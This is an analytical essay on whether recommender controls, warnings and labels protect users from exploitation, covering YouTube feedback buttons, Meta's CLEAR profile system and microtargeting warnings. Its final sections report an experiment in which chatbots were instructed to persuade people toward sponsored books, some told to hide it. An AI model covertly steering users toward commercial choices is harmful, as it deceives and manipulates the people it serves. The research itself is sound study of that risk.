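Some safeguards depend on the user. Controls let people correct a profile or steer their feed. Labels and warnings do not change the feed and rely on people to resist the influence they recognise.

A user control protects someone from exploitation only if it passes a four-part test. Suppose a recently bereaved woman no longer wants to see videos about grief.

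1. **She can read the inference.** Her settings list grief among her interests, in words she can judge.
2. **Her edit persists.** Grief stays off the list and out of the feed until she changes her mind, even if she watches one more video about it.
3. **The feed changes.** She gets fewer grief videos than she would have got without the edit.
4. **Harm or unwanted influence falls.** The app distresses her less, or she spends less time on videos she wishes she had skipped.

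A company can check the first three parts with its own records and a short survey, but to check the fourth, it has to find out what happened to people. The control could pass the first three and fail the fourth if the system replaced the grief videos with equally upsetting ones about illness.

### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 report by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, describes an experiment with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video that YouTube suggested. Clicking it made the extension press one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random for each volunteer. In a control group, the button did nothing. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, Mozilla's researchers rated the similarity of 40,000 pairs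 of videos to measure how often YouTube kept recommending videos like the rejected ones.

Engadget reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, "Dislike" prevented 12 per cent and "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent.

An audit from August 2022 found that "Not interested" worked far better. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had artificial accounts watch 40 videos each on one of four topics, such as alt-right politics or hostility to religion. Each account then used one remedy repeatedly. Pressing "Not interested" on homepage videos about the topic worked best, removing 88 per cent of them on average. The recommendations beside a playing video hardly changed with any remedy, but watching the 40 videos hadn't changed them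 much either.

The artificial accounts pressed the button whenever the topic appeared and watched nothing more about it. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as usual, so they may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected. They could also reject any video for any reason, whereas the accounts worked from fixed lists of channels. The 88 per cent is therefore roughly what a patient and consistent user could achieve, and the 11 per cent is closer to ordinary use. An assessor investigating exploitation should give more weight to the lower figure, because the people most at risk may be those who can't stop watching.

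Many people also don't know the button exists. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44 per cent were unaware of it, while 82.8 per cent of the rest had used it against unwanted recommendations. So about 46 per cent of all respondents had used it. Even if each of them got the full 88 per cent reduction, unwanted recommendations would fall by only about 41 per cent on average across all users.

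YouTube's buttons fail the first part of the test because someone who presses "Not interested" can't see what the system had inferred or how the click changed it. The buttons pass the third part, but how well they do so differs greatly between the two experiments. Both experiments counted recommendations, so neither tested the fourth part.

### Why a click can wear off

A click on a feedback button is ambiguous. In an example from Meta (2022), pressing "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible could mean the person wants fewer posts by the cousin or fewer posts about cars. Meta handled this at the time by putting these clicks in one sequence with the rest of a person's recent activity and computing an embedding from all of it.

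If a system treats a user's instruction as one more event, later events can outweigh it. In the cooking and distress example, pressing "Not interested" once lowers the distress score from 0.69 to 0.48 if the system logs it as a response of 0. Watching two more distressing videos to the end then raises the score to 0.75, higher than before the user pressed the button.

A reset has the same weakness. In *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) explains that after a reset, Instagram starts personalising again from whatever the user does next. If a reset returned both scores in the example to 0, three distressing videos would bring the distress score back to 0.66. Someone who wants a fresh start may be happy for the system to learn again, but Trattner points out that a person who removes one interest may reasonably expect it to stay removed.

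### CLEAR, Meta's editable profile

Meta's Your Algorithm, a setting on Instagram, lists a person's inferred interests and lets them change the list. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it. Parts of the system have been in use for more than a year, and it now serves four areas of Instagram and Facebook. It builds the list in four steps.

1. **Writing.** A language model reads a selection of the user's recent activity, chosen to cover a range of subjects, and proposes interests in ordinary words.
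2. **Grounding.** The system searches the user's own history for events that support each phrase. It looks for events with related content and for events close to the phrase in an embedding space that reflects which items people tend to engage with together. It drops an interest with fewer than three supporting events and merges phrases that depend on the same events.
3. **Display.** After applying rules on sensitive subjects, it shows the user the highest-ranked interests.
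4. **Storage.** It keeps the user's additions and removals apart from the model's inferences and gives them precedence. An inferred interest can expire when the evidence for it fades, but the user's own edits last until the user changes them.

Suppose a user adds painting and removes reality television. An added interest doesn't need supporting events, so the system can look for painting videos immediately. It searches by keyword and by embedding, and it can use a generative model to suggest more. If the user has watched painting videos before, the system also looks for items that people tend to watch alongside them. Each candidate must pass a check that it is about painting.

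The candidates then join the ordinary pool, where they would often rank below videos on subjects the user has watched for years. The ranking stage therefore temporarily boosts them and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. A counter tracks how many painting videos the user has seen lately, so the system can hold some back when there are too many and fetch more when there are too few. For reality television, a filter removes matching videos before they reach the feed.

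### How CLEAR does on the four-part test

Meta asked 393 users to rate 7,261 displayed interests, and they judged about 88.5 per cent accurate, leaving an average of roughly two wrong entries per person. Users said 41 per cent of the rejected interests reflected things they had viewed without being interested in them, 29 per cent reflected passing interests, and 21 per cent were of no personal interest. In the largest group, viewing was a poor sign of interest, as it is when someone watches a car crash to the end and wishes they hadn't.

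The 88.5 per cent figure covers only what is on the list. Requiring three supporting events raised the share of listed interests that were correct from 69.9 to 77.4 per cent, judged against a reference profile written by a language model, but cut the share of reference interests that appeared on the list from 46.2 to 28.7 per cent. In another test, 54.4 per cent of the events in people's histories matched at least one interest in the profile. The profile didn't reflect the rest, but the ordinary recommender could still learn from them. Guo and colleagues say that CLEAR doesn't make the system's whole internal state visible.

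There is good evidence that adding interests changes the feed. On average, 79.6 per cent of the interests people added were followed by a matching video later the same day. To find out how much of this was due to CLEAR, Meta randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with successively more of the system switched off.

| Component switched off, in order | Fall in same-day delivery, in percentage points |
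|---|---|
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 |
| Searches for matching videos | 13.7 |
| All of them | 33.5 |

The order of removal affects the split between the components but not the total. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that about 46 per cent of new interests would have been followed by a matching video anyway. This is approximate because the two figures are defined slightly differently.

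The results are weaker for removals, which people depend on to escape a harmful subject. Meta compared its existing filter with the same filter plus a step that demotes similar videos. The added step cut the share of removed interests that came back on the same day by 11.8 per cent. After 28 days, the cut was 24 per cent.

These are relative figures, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often removed interests came back before the change. An 11.8 per cent cut would lower a return rate of 50 per cent to about 44 per cent, and a rate of 5 per cent to about 4.4 per cent. The comparison also measures only what the extra step added to the filter, not how much a person gains by removing an interest. To measure that, Meta would need a group of users who asked for a removal and didn't get it. That is hard to justify for distressing subjects, but artificial accounts could be used instead.

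Meta also compared the videos it attributed to people's stated interests with the other recommendations those people received. People liked the interest-based videos more often (11.55 per cent compared with 9.90), but skipped more of them within three seconds and spent 10 per cent less time on each. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that a platform that ranks mainly by watch time has a reason to keep such a control weak.

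Meta ran all these tests on its own system, and none of them measured persuasion or well-being. CLEAR does well on the first part of the test, for the interests it displays, and on the third part, for additions. There is no evidence on the fourth part.

### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Instagram and Facebook have extended these controls quickly. Social Media Today reports that Instagram first tested Your Algorithm on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, then added it to the Explore page in April and the main feed later. On 13 October 2026 Facebook began letting people describe what they want in their own words. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that people can type to a chatbot or edit a list of topics. Facebook says their recommendations change immediately in response. It may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses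 "Interested" or "Not interested", which should help in cases like the cousin's convertible.

These settings mainly concern recommended posts. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* notes that users can't ask for fewer advertisements. A person in debt who removed every topic about borrowing could therefore still get the expensive lender's advertisement if the auction predicted they would apply.

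Suppose someone tells Facebook to stop recommending videos about illness, then watches one that still appears. Trattner reports that Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, so it is unclear whether the instruction or the viewing takes precedence. In CLEAR, later inferences can't overwrite a removal from the list. But the viewing still enters the ordinary recommender's training data, and the feed can still include illness videos that the filter doesn't recognise. An edit can therefore persist in the settings while its effect on the feed weakens, so an assessor has to check both.

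Platforms have a reason to consider behaviour as well as settings, because people change their minds without updating their settings. A request made during a bad month to see less of something may later be out of date. But some people want their instructions to guard against lapses such as watching one more video, much as most participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues chose screen-time limits they couldn't easily override. Viewing without interest also accounted for 41 per cent of rejected interests, which suggests that a single viewing is poor evidence of a change of mind. Platforms can ask users whether their preferences have changed.

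Trattner would require a pause or removal to last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while softer requests to "show less" could keep adapting to behaviour. The platform should also explain what will appear instead. People need to be told which kind of request they are making, and durations currently vary a good deal. Meta's *User Control* says that people can pause suggested posts on Facebook for 30 days. It also says that hiding a post "will train our systems" to show fewer like it, but gives no period. PPC Land reports that a written request on Threads, Meta's text-based network, lasts three days. Users make the request in a public post, so a bereaved user would have to announce what she wanted to avoid.

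The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors say that users' feedback should have lasting effects, and Trattner would extend the principle to adults. To test whether feedback lasts, an auditor could give three groups of artificial accounts the same interest. The first group changes nothing. The second removes the interest and skips anything related to it. The third removes it but watches one related video a day to the end. If, after a month, only the third group gets as many related videos as the first, behaviour has overridden the instruction. If the second group does too, the removal doesn't work at all.

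The fourth part of the test needs real people. A platform could show the control prominently to a random half of users who say that their feed upsets them, then ask both halves a month later how distressed they were and what they wished they hadn't watched. As in the feed experiments, it should compare everyone in one half with everyone in the other, whether or not they used the control. If one person in ten used the control and it reduced their distress by 0.3 SD, the average effect would be 0.03 SD. Detecting that would take about 17,400 people in each half, which Meta could easily recruit.

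### Warnings on tailored advertisements

A warning doesn't change the feed or give people anything to edit, so it can only work by making them harder to influence. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies of a warning, using British political advertisements that had run on Facebook. They chose participants who scored especially high or low on openness to experience, and used a language model to estimate which advertisements would appeal to each group.

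Each person rated five advertisements that didn't match their personality and ten that did. Before five of the matched ones, a popup appeared and stayed until the person closed it. In the later two studies, the popup said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a result of psychological microtargeting. The table gives average persuasiveness ratings on a five-point scale.

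| Study | Participants | Not matched | Matched | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Matched advertisements kept most of their advantage despite the warning. In a statistical model that also accounted for how closely each advertisement fitted the reader, the warning lowered ratings by 0.026, 0.033 and 0.063. Only the 0.063 reduction was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.046).

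Carrella and colleagues go further and call the warning's effect practically equivalent to zero, because it fell within 0.126 points of zero in every study. That margin is too wide, because the advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could remove half of that advantage and still count as having no effect. Combining the three estimates gives a reduction of about 0.04 points, or roughly a quarter of the advantage. The studies show that the warning doesn't neutralise tailoring, though it may still weaken it.

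Carrella and colleagues also measured how participants rated the advertisements, not whether their views or behaviour changed. They suggest that some participants may have read the popup as confirmation that an advertisement suited them. Participants also knew that the researchers had matched the advertisements using surveys they had willingly answered. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which advertisements became less effective once people learned that the targeting used information inferred about them or gathered on other sites. A warning that explains how a platform obtained the profile might therefore reduce an advertisement's effect more than one that only mentions tailoring.

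### Training people to spot tailoring

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tried to train people to recognise tailored advertisements. They used ten of the beauty advertisements that Matz and colleagues had written for introverts and extraverts, and asked British women aged 18 to 40 which ones targeted their own personality. In the first experiment, half of the 284 participants began by completing a short questionnaire on extraversion and learning how they compared with other people. These women classified 90 per cent of the advertisements correctly, compared with 64 per cent for women who had completed an unrelated questionnaire and the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

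A second experiment, with 544 participants, tested which component had made the difference. Women who only read a description of extraversion got 72 per cent right, about the same as the 70 per cent among those who read an unrelated description. Women who also completed the extraversion questionnaire, without any feedback, got 83 per cent right. Knowing which trait an advertiser was using didn't help unless people also thought about where they stood on it.

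This result is useful for the many notices that only describe how a platform personalises, but it depended on favourable conditions. Participants knew that every advertisement targeted one of two personality types, and the training concerned the trait those advertisements targeted. A feed can use hundreds of unnamed signals, so people would seldom know what to reflect on.

The experiments measured whether participants recognised tailored advertisements. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues leave to later research whether recognising them makes them less persuasive. Carrella's results give reason to doubt it, because the advertisements kept most of their persuasive advantage even when the popup labelled them as tailored.

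### Sponsored books and a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured shopping choices directly in an experiment. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored books first. The rest each talked to one of five language models.

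The researchers measured recognition by asking participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The recognition score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
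| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The rise from 22.4 to 61.2 per cent came mostly from the instruction to persuade, since people using a chatbot without it chose sponsored books only slightly more often than those using the search engine. The labels and warning doubled the recognition score but reduced the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The published standard errors imply an interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even a fall of 12 points would leave the rate at more than twice that of the search engine. The labelled version ran in a separate study about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one from a single randomised experiment.

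The sponsored books were random rather than matched to anyone's profile, so the experiment doesn't measure what an inferred profile adds. The chatbots did tailor their descriptions to what people said in the conversation, and a real seller with purchase histories might be more persuasive. The experiment is useful to an assessor as a test of labels.

The study also offers some evidence on regret. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and did so about as often in every version. After researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions, compared with 1.2 for the search engine. Salvi and colleagues take the stable choices as a sign of genuine conviction. But roughly two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few cared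 much about what they had picked, and people might react differently if the product were a loan.

### Recognising an influence and resisting it

To resist influence, people must first recognize it. They must also want to resist it, know how far it has moved them, and have enough information to choose differently.

Carrella and colleagues suspect that people may be pleased to learn that an advertisement suits their personality. Even someone who wants to discount the advertisement cannot know by how much. Carrella and colleagues compare this with research on misinformation, in which a false claim keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have accepted a correction.

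In the sponsored-book study, the chatbots praised the sponsored books and either added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. This treatment of the other books was the tactic most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored one. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so the association doesn't prove that they caused the choices, but it suggests why the label helped so little. A reader who saw "Sponsored" beside a novel had reason to distrust the praise for it, but still had little information about the other novels, including any she might have enjoyed more.

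Labels can also make a practice easier to defend without making it much less effective. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as necessarily hidden, so a seller who labels every sponsored book has a good argument that nobody was manipulated. Exploitation doesn't have to be hidden, so even a clear label would not excuse a loan offer that was shown to people because they were desperate and that they regretted accepting.

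Changing the system's instructions worked much better than disclosing them. When sponsored books were still listed first but the chatbot was not told to persuade, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, 34.4 percentage points fewer than when it was told to. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims and having independent auditors inspect the instructions. Auditors would have to compare the instructions with records of real conversations, because five models told to hide their persuasion still shifted people's choices, while fewer than 15 per cent of participants noticed any bias.
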